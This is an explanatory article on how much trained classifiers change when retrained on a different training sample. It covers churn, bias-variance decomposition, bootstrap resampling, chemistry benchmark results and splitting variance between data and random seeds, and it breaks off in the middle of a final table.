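# Sensitivity of Trained Networks to the Choice of Training Sample

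## What a fair training sample is and why two of them differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers so that the function fits a collection of examples. Chance partly determines which examples are in the collection. A hospital that trains a network to read X-rays, for example, uses the X-rays of the patients who happened to come in. If other patients from the same neighbourhoods had come in over the same years, the hospital would have a somewhat different network, and some future patients would get a different reading. A network's sensitivity to its training sample is how much its predictions depend on this chance selection of examples.

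Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often classifiers trained on different samples disagree. On nine chemistry data sets, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found that pairs of classifiers whose accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average gave different labels to 8 to 22% of the test molecules. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, but explaining why requires a precise definition of a fair training sample.

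### The population and the sample

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the standard framework in *Understanding Machine Learning* with an example about papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to use a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it will taste good, and has some papayas to taste first. The framework has a set of possible inputs (combinations of colour and softness), a set of labels (tasty or not), and a probability distribution that determines how often each kind of papaya turns up. Everything the newcomer knows about this distribution comes from the tasted papayas.

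That distribution is the *population*. It is closer to the chance mechanism that produces papayas than to a finite collection of them, so one can imagine drawing from it repeatedly without running out. In the textbook's simplest version, a fixed rule gives each input one correct label. More generally, the population is a distribution over input-label pairs, so the same input can appear with different labels.

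A *fair sample* is a set of N such pairs, each drawn from the population independently of the others. (Statisticians write "iid", for independent and identically distributed.) Ten X-rays of one patient are not independent draws, and papayas from a single stall are not draws from the whole market. Fairness depends on how the set is drawn, not on what it contains, so a fair draw of 20 papayas can, by bad luck, contain no soft ones.

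A *learner* is any fixed procedure that takes a sample S and returns a predictor, which Prastalo and Jablonka write as f_S. Sample sensitivity concerns how the predictions change when S changes.

### Training, seeds and test accuracy

For a network, the learner reduces a *loss*, a number that is small when the network's output matches the label and large when it does not. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch, passing through the whole sample many times. Prastalo and Jablonka use batches of 64 examples and 30 passes through the sample for their small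 networks. After training, the network gives each class a score, and its predicted label is the class with the highest score.

This procedure is itself partly random, because the program picks the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. With the same sample and seed, the program should produce the same network, apart from small differences that arise when parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order. *Retraining* means running the procedure again with a new sample, a new seed, or both.

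*Test accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on a separate fair sample not used in training. It estimates the performance of one particular predictor. In *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, Efron and Tibshirani (1997) distinguish the error rate of the predictor trained on the actual training set from the average error rate over all the training sets that could have been drawn. A single predictor's error rate is itself an average over inputs, so two predictors can have the same error rate but make mistakes on different inputs.

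### A learner with one threshold

A small example isolates the effect. It is made up for the purpose, and its arithmetic comes from no published source.

Inputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The true class is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, and every label is correct. The learner gets n examples, finds the highest negative one and the lowest positive one, and puts its threshold halfway between them. (If all the examples fall on one side of 0.5 it has no such pair, but with n = 20 this happens in about two samples in a million.)

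Suppose that in sample A the highest negative example is at 0.47 and the lowest positive one is at 0.51. The learner sets its threshold at 0.49 and is wrong on the 1% of inputs between 0.49 and 0.50. In sample B the two examples are at 0.48 and 0.56, so the learner sets its threshold at 0.52 and is wrong on 2% of inputs. The two predictors are 99% and 98% accurate, and they disagree on the 3% of inputs between 0.49 and 0.52.

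Let L be the distance from 0.5 down to the nearest example and R the distance up to the nearest example. The threshold is then 0.5 + (R − L)/2, so the error is |R − L|/2. With n examples on an interval of length 1, L and R each average about 1/n. Unless n is very small, they behave like two independent exponential variables, which describe waiting times between random events. The absolute difference between two independent exponentials with the same mean is also exponential with that mean, so |R − L| averages about 1/n and the mean error is about 1/(2n).

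The disagreement between two such learners depends on where their thresholds fall.

- Half the time the thresholds are on opposite sides of 0.5. The region of disagreement is then the sum of the two errors, which averages 1/n.
- The other half of the time they are on the same side. The region is then the difference between the two errors, which averages 1/(2n), by the same fact about exponentials.

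The mean disagreement is the average of these, 3/(4n). For n = 20 the mean error is 2.5% and the mean disagreement 3.75%. (Without the exponential approximation the formulas are 1/(2(n+1)) and 1/(n+1) − 1/(4n+2), and they give 2.4% and 3.5%.)

The two predictors differ on every input between their thresholds, even though both samples are unbiased, every label is correct and the learner uses no randomness. Comparing their accuracies might not reveal this difference. For example, predictors with thresholds at 0.48 and 0.52 are both 98% accurate but disagree on 4% of inputs.

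The disagreement is also spread very unevenly across inputs. With n = 20, about a quarter of all pairs of learners assign different classes to an input at 0.53, but only about 1% do so at 0.60, and the disagreement is negligible at 0.9.

Learning theory usually treats this kind of variation as a small chance of drawing a bad sample. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) contains the standard calculation for a more cautious learner, which puts its threshold at the lowest positive example. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m examples fell within ε above the true threshold, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. With 20 examples, the chance of an error above 5% is at most 36%, and it takes about 60 examples to bring that bound below 5%. This kind of guarantee also limits how often two predictors disagree, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, but the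 limit is useful only when their errors are small.

### What "fair" rules out, and what it leaves

Selection bias is the most familiar way for a sample to be unfair. Suppose the threshold learner's training data never includes inputs between 0.4 and 0.7. As n grows, the highest negative example approaches 0.4, the lowest positive one approaches 0.7, and the threshold approaches 0.55. The learner is then wrong on 5% of the population however much data it gets. Two learners trained on different samples with this bias will agree almost perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the error they share.

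A population that changes after training has a similar effect. If the true boundary moves to 0.6, every well-trained threshold learner is wrong on the same stretch of inputs. Prastalo and Jablonka likewise say that their measure of disagreement does not describe how a model behaves when the deployment domain differs from the training population, which must be measured separately.

*On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (2020) deals with thresholds on the same uniform interval when each training label flips independently with probability η below one half. Learning remains possible, but the number of examples the guarantee requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is a factor of four when a quarter of the labels flip. Whether such a sample is fair depends on where the flips come from. If two competent radiologists would label the same X-ray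 differently, the variation is part of the population, and a fair sample will contain it. If a spreadsheet error swaps two columns in the training file, the labels no longer come from the population, and the sample is not fair.

Sampling error remains, which is the chance difference between a sample and the population it was drawn from. It shrinks as the sample grows, but for rare kinds of input it can stay large even in big samples. If a kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a fair sample of 1,000 examples contains none of it with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. The chance that exactly one of two such samples contains it is about 46.5%. Real populations have many rare kinds of input, so two fair samples, even fairly large ones, will nearly always differ in which ones they include.

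### Bootstrap samples

Almost nobody has a second fair sample to compare with the first. A laboratory that has paid for 1,000 measurements has usually spent its budget, and it would sensibly add any further measurements to the first 1,000. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the usual solution, a method for estimating how much a statistic varies from sample to sample. The method treats the one observed sample as if it were the population. A *bootstrap sample* consists of N draws *with replacement* from the N observed examples. Each example has probability 1/N on every draw, so the same one can appear more than once. Efron's justification is that the estimate would be exactly right if the observed sample matched the population, so it should be roughly right when the match is close.

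A bootstrap sample has N entries but fewer than N distinct ones. A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which tends to 1/e, or 0.368, as N grows. So a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original examples, and two independent bootstrap samples share about 40% of them (0.632²).

This makes them an imperfect substitute for two fresh samples, for two reasons that have opposite effects. The shared examples should make the two predictors more alike, while the loss of over a third of the distinct examples should make each predictor more erratic. For the threshold learner, one can calculate the net effect (again from scratch, and for large n). On either side of 0.5, two bootstrap samples have the same nearest example with probability 0.46, and otherwise their nearest examples are on average 1.58/n apart. Combining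 the two sides gives a mean disagreement of about 0.74/n, compared with 0.75/n for two fresh samples.

That is a close match, but about a fifth of bootstrap pairs produce exactly the same threshold, which pairs of fresh samples almost never do. This result is also for one particular learner, and the two effects may not balance for a network.

Efron and Tibshirani point out that a new draw from a continuous population has no chance of already being in the training set, whereas an example from the original sample is in a given bootstrap sample with probability 0.632. A fair comparison of two bootstrap-trained models therefore uses test inputs set aside before resampling starts. Bootstrap samples are also used in bagging, which averages the predictions of models trained on several of them.

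### A new seed, one changed example, or a new sample

"Stability of training" can refer to quite different experiments. The results below are for the threshold learner with n = 20.

| What changes between the two runs | How often the threshold moves | Mean disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the seed | never | 0 |
| One example, replaced by a fresh draw | about 19% of the time | about 0.5% |
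| The whole sample | always | about 3.75% |

The value for the seed is zero because this learner, unlike a network, makes no random choices. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that two models trained on the same data set can disagree if training is random and the class of possible models is not convex (meaning that the average of two models in the class may fall outside it). Networks in ordinary use meet both conditions. Changing the seed on fixed data is easy, but it cannot show how different data would have changed the model. The threshold learner would appear perfectly stable under this test.

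A learner that barely reacts to any single example can still give visibly different answers on a new sample. Replacing one example moves the threshold only if the old example was one of the two that bracket 0.5, or if the new one lands between those two. The mean disagreement is about 2/n², which falls much faster as n grows than the 3/(4n) for a new sample. With n = 20, 20 single replacements turn one sample into another. Each moves the threshold by 0.5% on average, so the total cannot exceed 10% on average. The actual figure is 3.75%, because many of the moves cancel.

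Eaton and colleagues define disagreement across wholly new samples as disagreement between two models trained on independent samples, with no coordination between the training runs. For networks, this means that the seed changes along with the data. The measured disagreement therefore includes some effect of the seed, and isolating the effect of the sample requires an experiment that varies the two separately.

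## How disagreement between retrained models is measured

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same test inputs and count how often their predicted classes differ. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, write this share, for N′ test inputs x_j, as

C = (1/N′) Σ 1[ŷ₁(x_j) ≠ ŷ₂(x_j)]

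where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the labels the two models predict, and the bracket counts as 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The usual name for this share is *churn*, which Banerjee and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper called *Launch and Iterate*. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so one can compute churn on inputs that nobody has labelled.

C describes one pair of models. Prastalo and Jablonka describe a learner by considering all the pairs of models it could produce. They define *cross-sample churn* at an input x as the probability that two models trained on independent fair samples predict different classes for x. The learner's overall cross-sample churn is the average of this probability over the population.

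### Churn at a single input

Suppose the classes are "yes" and "no", and a model retrained on a new sample predicts "yes" for a given input with probability p. Two independently retrained models disagree if one predicts "yes" and the other "no". This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so churn at that input is 2p(1 − p).

Churn is 18% at p = 0.9. This is higher than the 10% chance that a single model departs from the usual answer, because either of the two models can depart from it. Churn is 2% at p = 0.99 and 42% at p = 0.7. It reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5, where the training sample is equally likely to produce either answer for this input. With more than two classes, churn is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities.

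The exact value of p is unknown, but one can estimate the churn from a handful of retrainings. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if k of the models output "yes", then k(10 − k) of the pairs disagree. A nine-to-one split gives an estimate of 9/45, or 20%, and a five-to-five split gives 25/45, or about 56%. The second estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum of 50%, but over repeated sets of ten the estimates average to the true churn.

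Average churn doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across inputs. An overall churn of 16% could mean that every input has p of about 0.91 or 0.09, so every prediction is slightly unstable, or that 32% of inputs have p of 0.5 and predictions for the rest never change.

### Why accuracy hides it

On a two-class problem, two models that are each right on 80% of cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of cases, and their accuracies alone don't narrow that range. If they make their mistakes on the same 20% of cases, they agree everywhere. If their mistakes fall on entirely different cases, exactly one of them is wrong on 40% of cases, and they disagree on all of those. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases.

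Churn is at least the difference between the two accuracies and at most the sum of the two error rates. With two classes, every changed label makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Accuracy reflects only the net change, so it stays the same if 20 answers become wrong and 20 others become right.

### Squared disagreement and variance

Many models output a number rather than a class, such as a solubility or the probability of a disease. Their natural measure is *squared disagreement*, the average squared difference between two models' predictions on the same inputs. It is exactly related to a standard analysis of prediction error, which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied to networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992).

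They fix an input x and write f(x; D) for the prediction of a model trained on sample D. The best possible prediction, if one is scored by squared error, is the average label at x, written E[y | x]. For a single trained model, the expected squared error at x splits into two parts:

E[(y − f(x; D))²] = E[(y − E[y | x])²] + (f(x; D) − E[y | x])²

The first part is *noise*, the spread of the labels themselves at x, and no model can remove it. The second part depends on the training sample. Let m(x) be the average prediction over all samples of the same size. Adding and subtracting m(x) inside the square, and then averaging over samples, gives

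E_D[(f(x; D) − E[y | x])²] = (m(x) − E[y | x])² + E_D[(f(x; D) − m(x))²]

The cross term disappears because f(x; D) − m(x) averages to zero. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, which measures how far the average model is from the best prediction. The second is the *variance*, which measures how far individual models scatter around their average. Expected squared error is therefore noise plus squared bias plus variance.

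Now train two models on independent samples D and D′. Write their predictions as m + a and m + b, where a and b are independent, average to zero and each have variance V. The expected squared disagreement is

E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab] = V + V − 0 = 2V

Squared disagreement is thus twice the variance, on average. Noise and bias drop out completely, because both models face the same input and have the same average prediction. This makes variance easy to estimate without labels: train several models, average the squared gap over all pairs, and halve it. (If the seed changes too, V is the total variance from samples and seeds.)

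Geman and colleagues give the example of recovering a curve from 100 noisy readings at fixed positions, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. One estimator joins the dots. At the measured positions it has no bias, but its variance equals the noise variance, 0.04. Two such curves, fitted to independent sets of readings, therefore have an expected squared disagreement of 0.08 at those positions, or a typical gap of about 0.28. At the opposite extreme, an estimator that ignores the readings always returns the same curve. Its variance and disagreement are zero, but it will usually be badly biased, so low disagreement does not mean that a model is accurate.

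Churn is a special case of squared disagreement. With "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the squared difference between two labels is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A label that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and twice that variance is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two independent labels of this kind differ.

The decomposition of error does not apply as neatly to labels. Removing variance while keeping the average prediction always reduces squared error, but removing churn can increase classification error. If only 30% of retrained models classify an input correctly, churn there is 42%. Always giving the majority answer would remove all of that churn but raise the error at that input from 70% to 100%.

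### Differences that leave the label unchanged

A classifier's label changes only when its output crosses a boundary, so churn misses any change on one side of it. Prastalo and Jablonka therefore also report a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the classes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c))

This is zero when the distributions match, and it usually changes if one swaps P and Q. The *symmetric KL* is the average of the two directions, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. These pairs of predictions, made up for illustration, show how the measures differ:

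| Probability of "yes" from each model | Does the label change? | Squared difference | Symmetric KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | yes | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | no | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | no | 0.00008 | 0.010 |

Churn counts only the first pair as a disagreement, although the models are closest to agreeing in practice on that pair. The last pair has a tiny squared difference, but its symmetric KL is 13 times that of the first pair, because one model gives "no" ten times the probability that the other does. Churn is the right measure if a program acts only on the label, but squared difference and symmetric KL are more informative if it ranks candidates by probability.

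Banerjee and colleagues trained small image classifiers on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 12,000 training images and 4,000 test images. For each network they recorded the *logit gap*, the raw score for one class minus the raw score for the other. Two networks had similar accuracy, and similar churn relative to an average of the other networks, but one of them produced more uncertain outputs. They propose measuring roughly the share of test points one has to discard before a statistical test stops distinguishing a network's logit gaps from those of the averaged network. Because the test compares only the overall distributions, it would not separate two networks that gave the same mix of confident and uncertain outputs to different images, so the measure complements churn rather than replacing it.

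### Nine chemistry data sets

The most direct measurements of cross-sample churn come from Prastalo and Jablonka, who mainly aimed to compare methods for reducing it. Their baseline was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For most data sets, its input was a 2,048-bit fingerprint recording which chemical fragments a molecule contains.

They split each data set once into a fixed training pool and test set. They drew ten bootstrap samples from the pool, trained one network on each, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test molecules. The averages are below.

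| Data set and what the model predicts | Training examples | Accuracy | Accuracy gap within a pair (points) | Churn | Symmetric KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILI (liver injury) | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 | 16.8% | 0.75 |
| CYP2D6-Sub (breakdown by a liver enzyme) | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 | 13.3% | 0.64 |
| Pgp (blocking of a transport protein) | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 | 10.3% | 0.51 |
| BACE (blocking of an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's) | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 | 16.1% | 0.75 |
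| TADF (a type of light emission) | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 | 12.7% | 0.40 |
| MOF-thermal (heat stability of porous crystals) | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 | 21.8% | 0.38 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 0.50 |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 | 8.5% | 0.47 |
| AMES (damage to DNA) | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 | 15.2% | 1.12 |

The test set in the BACE row has 242 molecules. On average, two networks give different labels to about 39 of them, but their numbers of correct answers differ by only about four. This would happen if one network were right on about 22 of the 39 and the other on about 17.

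Other summary scores capture a little more of the disagreement than accuracy does. On CYP2D6-Sub, recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) differs by 10.5 points between two retrainings, and precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) differs by 9.9. Both differences are still smaller than the churn of 13.3%.

The last two columns rank the data sets quite differently. MOF-thermal has the highest churn and the lowest symmetric KL, which suggests that many of its changed labels come from outputs near the boundary. AMES has the highest symmetric KL with only moderate churn, so its networks must differ more in confidence. AMES also has by far the largest training set, so comparing the data sets shows no simple benefit from more data.

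The range of 8.0 to 21.8% depends on which data sets were included. Prastalo and Jablonka started with 17 and kept those with at least 60 test examples on which the network beat always predicting the most common class by at least five points. This rule is sensible because churn means little for a model that has learned almost nothing. But one of the three data sets they set aside as borderline, HIA, had a churn of only 2.1%. They list another, MOF-solvent, as a failure, although the network beat the baseline by 11.9 points in their own figures.

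The stated uncertainty is also too narrow for some purposes. The 95% interval for churn on BACE is 15.6 to 16.7%, but it comes from resampling the 45 pairs on one fixed split. Repeating the experiment on two other splits gave churn of 18.1% and 12.5%, the widest variation in the study, so the BACE figure is better read as somewhere between 12 and 18%.

#### More data helps only a little

Prastalo and Jablonka repeated the measurement on smaller BACE pools to separate the effect of sample size from that of task difficulty. Churn was 18.2% with a pool of 200 molecules, 19.6% with 300, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with all 968. Symmetric KL fell somewhat more clearly, from 0.89 to 0.55 nats at 800 molecules, then rose to 0.75 at 968.

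A power law with exponent −0.20 summarises how symmetric KL falls as the training set grows. Under that law, doubling the data cuts the disagreement by only 13%, and halving the disagreement takes 32 times as much data. The threshold learner's disagreement is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the data halves the disagreement.

Churn may also level off at a floor that more data cannot remove, but the evidence for this is thin. The pool never exceeds 968 molecules, the values at a given size vary by up to about 30% between splits, and the rise after 800 molecules appears on only two of the three splits. A slow decline would fit these numbers about as well as a floor.

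#### Where the changed labels are

On the three most imbalanced data sets, churn is two to four times higher for molecules of the rarer class. In CYP2D6-Sub, where about 30% of molecules are positive, two networks disagree on 25.1% of the positives and 8.2% of the negatives. In BBB-Martins, where the rarer class is molecules that do not enter the brain, they disagree on 18.0% of that class and 5.2% of the rest. In BBBP, they disagree on 15.7% of the rarer class and 6.4% of the other. The rates for the two classes are close in BACE, which is nearly balanced. An overall churn of 8% can therefore be misleading for someone interested in the rare cases.

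Churn is also concentrated in particular molecules. The 30% of test molecules with the highest churn account for 58 to 100% of all changed labels, depending on the data set. These figures are partly circular, because the same ten networks are used both to rank the molecules and to count the changed labels. When the ranking comes from a single pair of networks, the top 30% still account for 48 to 83%.

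A chemist often needs only a shortlist, so Prastalo and Jablonka also compared the ten molecules that each retrained model ranked as most promising. They measured the similarity of two lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of molecules on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.56 across data sets. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.56 share about seven molecules, and at 0.03 they usually share one or none.

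On three further data sets with continuous quantities to predict, the average absolute difference between the predictions of two retrained models was 42 to 57% of the model's mean absolute error.

### Are bootstrap samples a good stand-in?

These chemistry figures compare bootstrap samples of one pool, but cross-sample churn is defined for fresh samples. For BACE, each bootstrap sample contains about 612 of the pool's 968 distinct molecules, and any two samples share about 387, or 40% of the pool. The effects of the overlap and the lost examples on churn nearly cancel for the threshold learner, but other learners need to be tested separately.

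A data set large enough to supply many fresh samples allows a direct test. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, ran one on ACSEmployment, a set of about 1.8 million records from a United States census survey, in which the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They trained 253 decision trees (models that classify by asking a sequence of simple questions) under each of several conditions:

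- every tree used the same 7,000 records;
- each tree used 2,800 or 4,200 records, drawn with replacement from one set of 7,000;
- each tree used 7,000 fresh records.

The trees' settings and seeds varied in the same way in every condition. For each person in a test set, Frohnapfel and colleagues computed the *conflict ratio*, the share of models that give the less common answer. If the conflict ratio is c, churn for that person is 2c(1 − c), apart from a small correction for the finite number of models. They then counted the people with a conflict ratio above 0.4, or churn above 48%.

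Retraining on the same sample found the fewest people on whom the models disagreed. The bootstrap and fresh-sample conditions gave similar conflict ratios for individuals, but both bootstrap conditions put more people above 0.4 than the fresh samples did. On this data, resampling therefore overstated the number of people whose predictions were split almost evenly.

The exaggeration may have little to do with bootstrapping itself, because these samples were much smaller than ordinary bootstrap samples. Drawing 2,800 times from 7,000 records gives about 2,300 distinct records, and drawing 4,200 times gives about 3,200, whereas each tree trained on fresh data had 7,000. Any two resampled sets also shared only 11% of the pool at the smaller size and 20% at the larger, compared with 40% for full-size bootstrap samples. Both differences increase disagreement, so the result doesn't show how a full-size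 bootstrap would have performed.

Frohnapfel and colleagues ran a second experiment on artificial data for which the correct conflict ratios are known. Half of the points lie in a region where the two classes overlap completely, so the correct ratio is 0.5 there and 0 elsewhere. Trees trained on one fixed sample of 8,000 points agreed far too often in the overlap region, while trees trained on fresh samples gave the correct ratios. Bootstrap sets of only 800 draws came close, even with 200 models, and fell short only on the number of points with a conflict ratio near the maximum. The error is in the opposite direction from the one in the employment data.

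Frohnapfel and colleagues repeated the employment experiment with small neural networks and again found more contested people when they varied the data than when they reused one sample. The bootstrap is therefore a reasonable rough guide, and clearly better than leaving the data fixed. But whether it overestimates or underestimates true cross-sample churn seems to depend on the learner, the data and the number of draws, so a bootstrap figure is not a reliable upper or lower limit.

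### Churn against a model already in use

Companies often measure churn for a different purpose: to find out how many users will see a changed result if a newly trained model replaces the deployed one. Prastalo and Jablonka point out that much of the earlier work on churn concerns this comparison. The formula for C is the same, but one of the two models is fixed.

Expected churn changes when one of the two models is already deployed, because that model's predictions are fixed. Suppose the replacement has a 90% chance of predicting "yes" on an input. The chance of a change is 10% if the deployed model predicts "yes" and 90% if it predicts "no". Cross-sample churn averages these two cases, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 18%. Likewise, the expected squared disagreement with a fixed model is the variance counted once, not twice as it is for two retrained models, plus the squared distance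 between the fixed model's prediction and the replacements' average prediction. An unusual deployed model will show high churn against every replacement, however stable the new training procedure is.

The replacement model also usually differs from the old one by more than chance. It may be trained on the old data plus a new batch, and its designers may have changed the inputs or the architecture. Some of the churn is then desirable, because if accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, at least 3% of the predicted labels must change.

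On BACE, Prastalo and Jablonka compared networks trained on separate bootstrap samples of one pool and found that 16.1% of labels differed. They introduce this result with the example of a classifier retrained on a new batch of assay results, but their experiment did not add a batch. A laboratory that keeps its old measurements and adds some new ones changes less of its training data than this resampling does, so it should probably expect fewer changed labels if the new measurements come from the same population.

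## How much comes from the sample and how much from the training run

Networks retrained on new samples disagree because of both the sample and the seed. Separating the two effects requires splitting the variance of a prediction into parts.

### Two ways to split the variance

Fix one input, and write f(D, s) for the prediction of a network trained on sample D with seed s. Let g(D) be the average of f(D, s) over all seeds, and let m be the average over both seeds and samples. Then

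f − m = (g(D) − m) + (f − g(D))

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the *law of total variance*:

Var(f) = Var_D(g(D)) + E_D[Var_s(f | D)]

The cross term vanishes because f − g(D) averages to zero over the seeds for every sample. Var_D(g(D)) is the *sampling variance*, the variation across samples that remains after averaging over seeds. E_D[Var_s(f | D)] is the *seed variance*, the variation across seeds on a fixed sample, averaged over samples.

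The same argument works if one swaps the sample and the seed. The total stays the same, but the shares can change completely. Suppose, in a made-up case, that there are only two samples and two seeds, all equally likely, with these predictions:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sample B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The total variance is 0.05. Averaging over seeds first gives 0.7 for sample A and 0.5 for sample B. The variance of those two averages is 0.01, which leaves 0.04, or 80% of the total, for the seed. Averaging over samples first gives 0.6 for both seeds, which attributes all of the variance to the sample.

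Both calculations are correct. Seed 1 gives a higher prediction than seed 2 on sample A and a lower one on sample B, so the seed's effect depends on the sample.

### A separate term for the interaction

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give this joint effect its own term:

- V_D = Var_D(E_s[f | D]), the variance that the sample explains alone;
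- V_S = Var_s(E_D[f | s]), the variance that the seed explains alone;
- V_DS = Var(f) − V_D − V_S, the *interaction*, which is the extra variance that the two explain together.

In the made-up case these are 0.01, 0 and 0.04. The interaction is never negative. Statisticians call this method analysis of variance. Adlam and Pennington prove that only one split treats all the sources alike and makes the variance explained by any group of sources equal the sum of the terms within that group.

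V_D is the sampling variance as defined above, but the seed variance equals V_S + V_DS. This affects what an experiment on pairs of networks can show. The definitions imply the following values for the expected squared disagreement:

| What differs between the two networks | Expected squared disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| Only the seed | 2(V_S + V_DS) |
| Only the sample | 2(V_D + V_DS) |
| Both | 2(V_D + V_S + V_DS) |

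Keeping the seed fixed while changing the sample therefore doesn't isolate the sampling variance, because the result still includes the interaction between sample and seed. Adding the results of a seed-only and a sample-only experiment counts that interaction twice. With a third experiment that changes both, one can recover the interaction by adding the first two results, subtracting the third and halving what remains.

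The method extends to more sources. Adlam and Pennington divide the sample into its inputs and the random noise in its labels. Together with the network's initial weights, these make three sources and seven terms: one for each source, one for each pair, and one for all three together.

### Where the interaction becomes unbounded

Adlam and Pennington calculate these terms exactly for a simplified two-layer network. Its first layer keeps its random initial weights, and training fits only the second layer. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions.

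At the *interpolation threshold*, the network has just enough hidden units to fit every training example exactly. In this model, that means as many hidden units as examples. Without a penalty on large weights, the variance term for the interaction between the training inputs and the initial weights grows without limit there. So does the term for the three-way interaction of those two with label noise, but the bias and all the other variance terms remain finite. Label noise therefore raises the peak in test error, but the peak would exist without it.

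At the threshold, the order of averaging determines which source seems responsible for the peak. Averaging over seeds first makes the seed variance unbounded, so the initial weights look like the cause, while averaging over samples first makes the training data look like the cause. Adlam and Pennington explain that the peak needs both sources, so averaging over many networks removes it whether the networks differ in their initial weights or in their data.

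Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently arrived at the same split for a related model with a different kind of random first layer. They also found that the interaction between sample and initialisation can be larger than the effect of either alone. In their model, the peak can appear when the penalty on large weights is small and fixed, but not when it is set to its best value.

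Most networks in use are further from this situation, because training changes all their layers and many have far more weights than they need to fit their data. The theory shows that the interaction can be large, but only experiments can show how large it is in an ordinary network.

### Experiments that point in different directions

Three studies of trained networks seem to disagree about which source matters more. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found that the sample dominates in wide networks, meaning networks with many units per layer. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also found that resampling the data had the largest effect. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that training randomness dominates. Their designs differ in important ways:

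| Study | Networks | What varied | Quantity measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neal | One hidden layer, for images | 10 resampled training sets, each with 10 seeds, at every width | Squared variation in individual predictions |
| Bouthillier and colleagues | Five networks, for images, text and protein binding | One source at a time, with 200 runs for each | Performance on a test set |
| Jain and Bates | Four networks, for images and text | 4 or 10 reweighted training sets, each with as many seeds | Variation in individual predicted probabilities, based on entropy |

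#### Individual predictions

Neal's networks classified small photographs and house numbers. As he made them wider, the sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Once the networks had more than enough weights to fit the data, the seed variance fell, so the total variance fell too.

He explains the fall with a linear model that has more weights, N, than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions the weights keep their random initial values. If each starts with variance 1/N, their contribution to the variance of the prediction at input x is

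‖P⊥x‖² / N

where P⊥x is the part of x that lies outside the directions spanned by the training inputs. This contribution shrinks as N grows, provided that the length of x grows more slowly than √N. Neal proves a similar result for networks, but only under strong assumptions, including that training always finds the same solution in the directions that matter for the task.

Adlam and Pennington object that Neal's "variance due to optimization" also contains the interaction between sample and seed. The objection to the name is fair, but it strengthens Neal's conclusion about wide networks, because the sampling variance was larger even with all of the interaction counted towards the seed.

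Jain and Bates measured variation with *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is higher when a prediction spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. Their total is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities. They split it in the same way as the law of total variance, into a resampling term and a seed term. Across test inputs, the resampling term was consistently smaller:

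| Task | Training examples | Seeds per training set | Resampling term relative to seed term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 10 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 |

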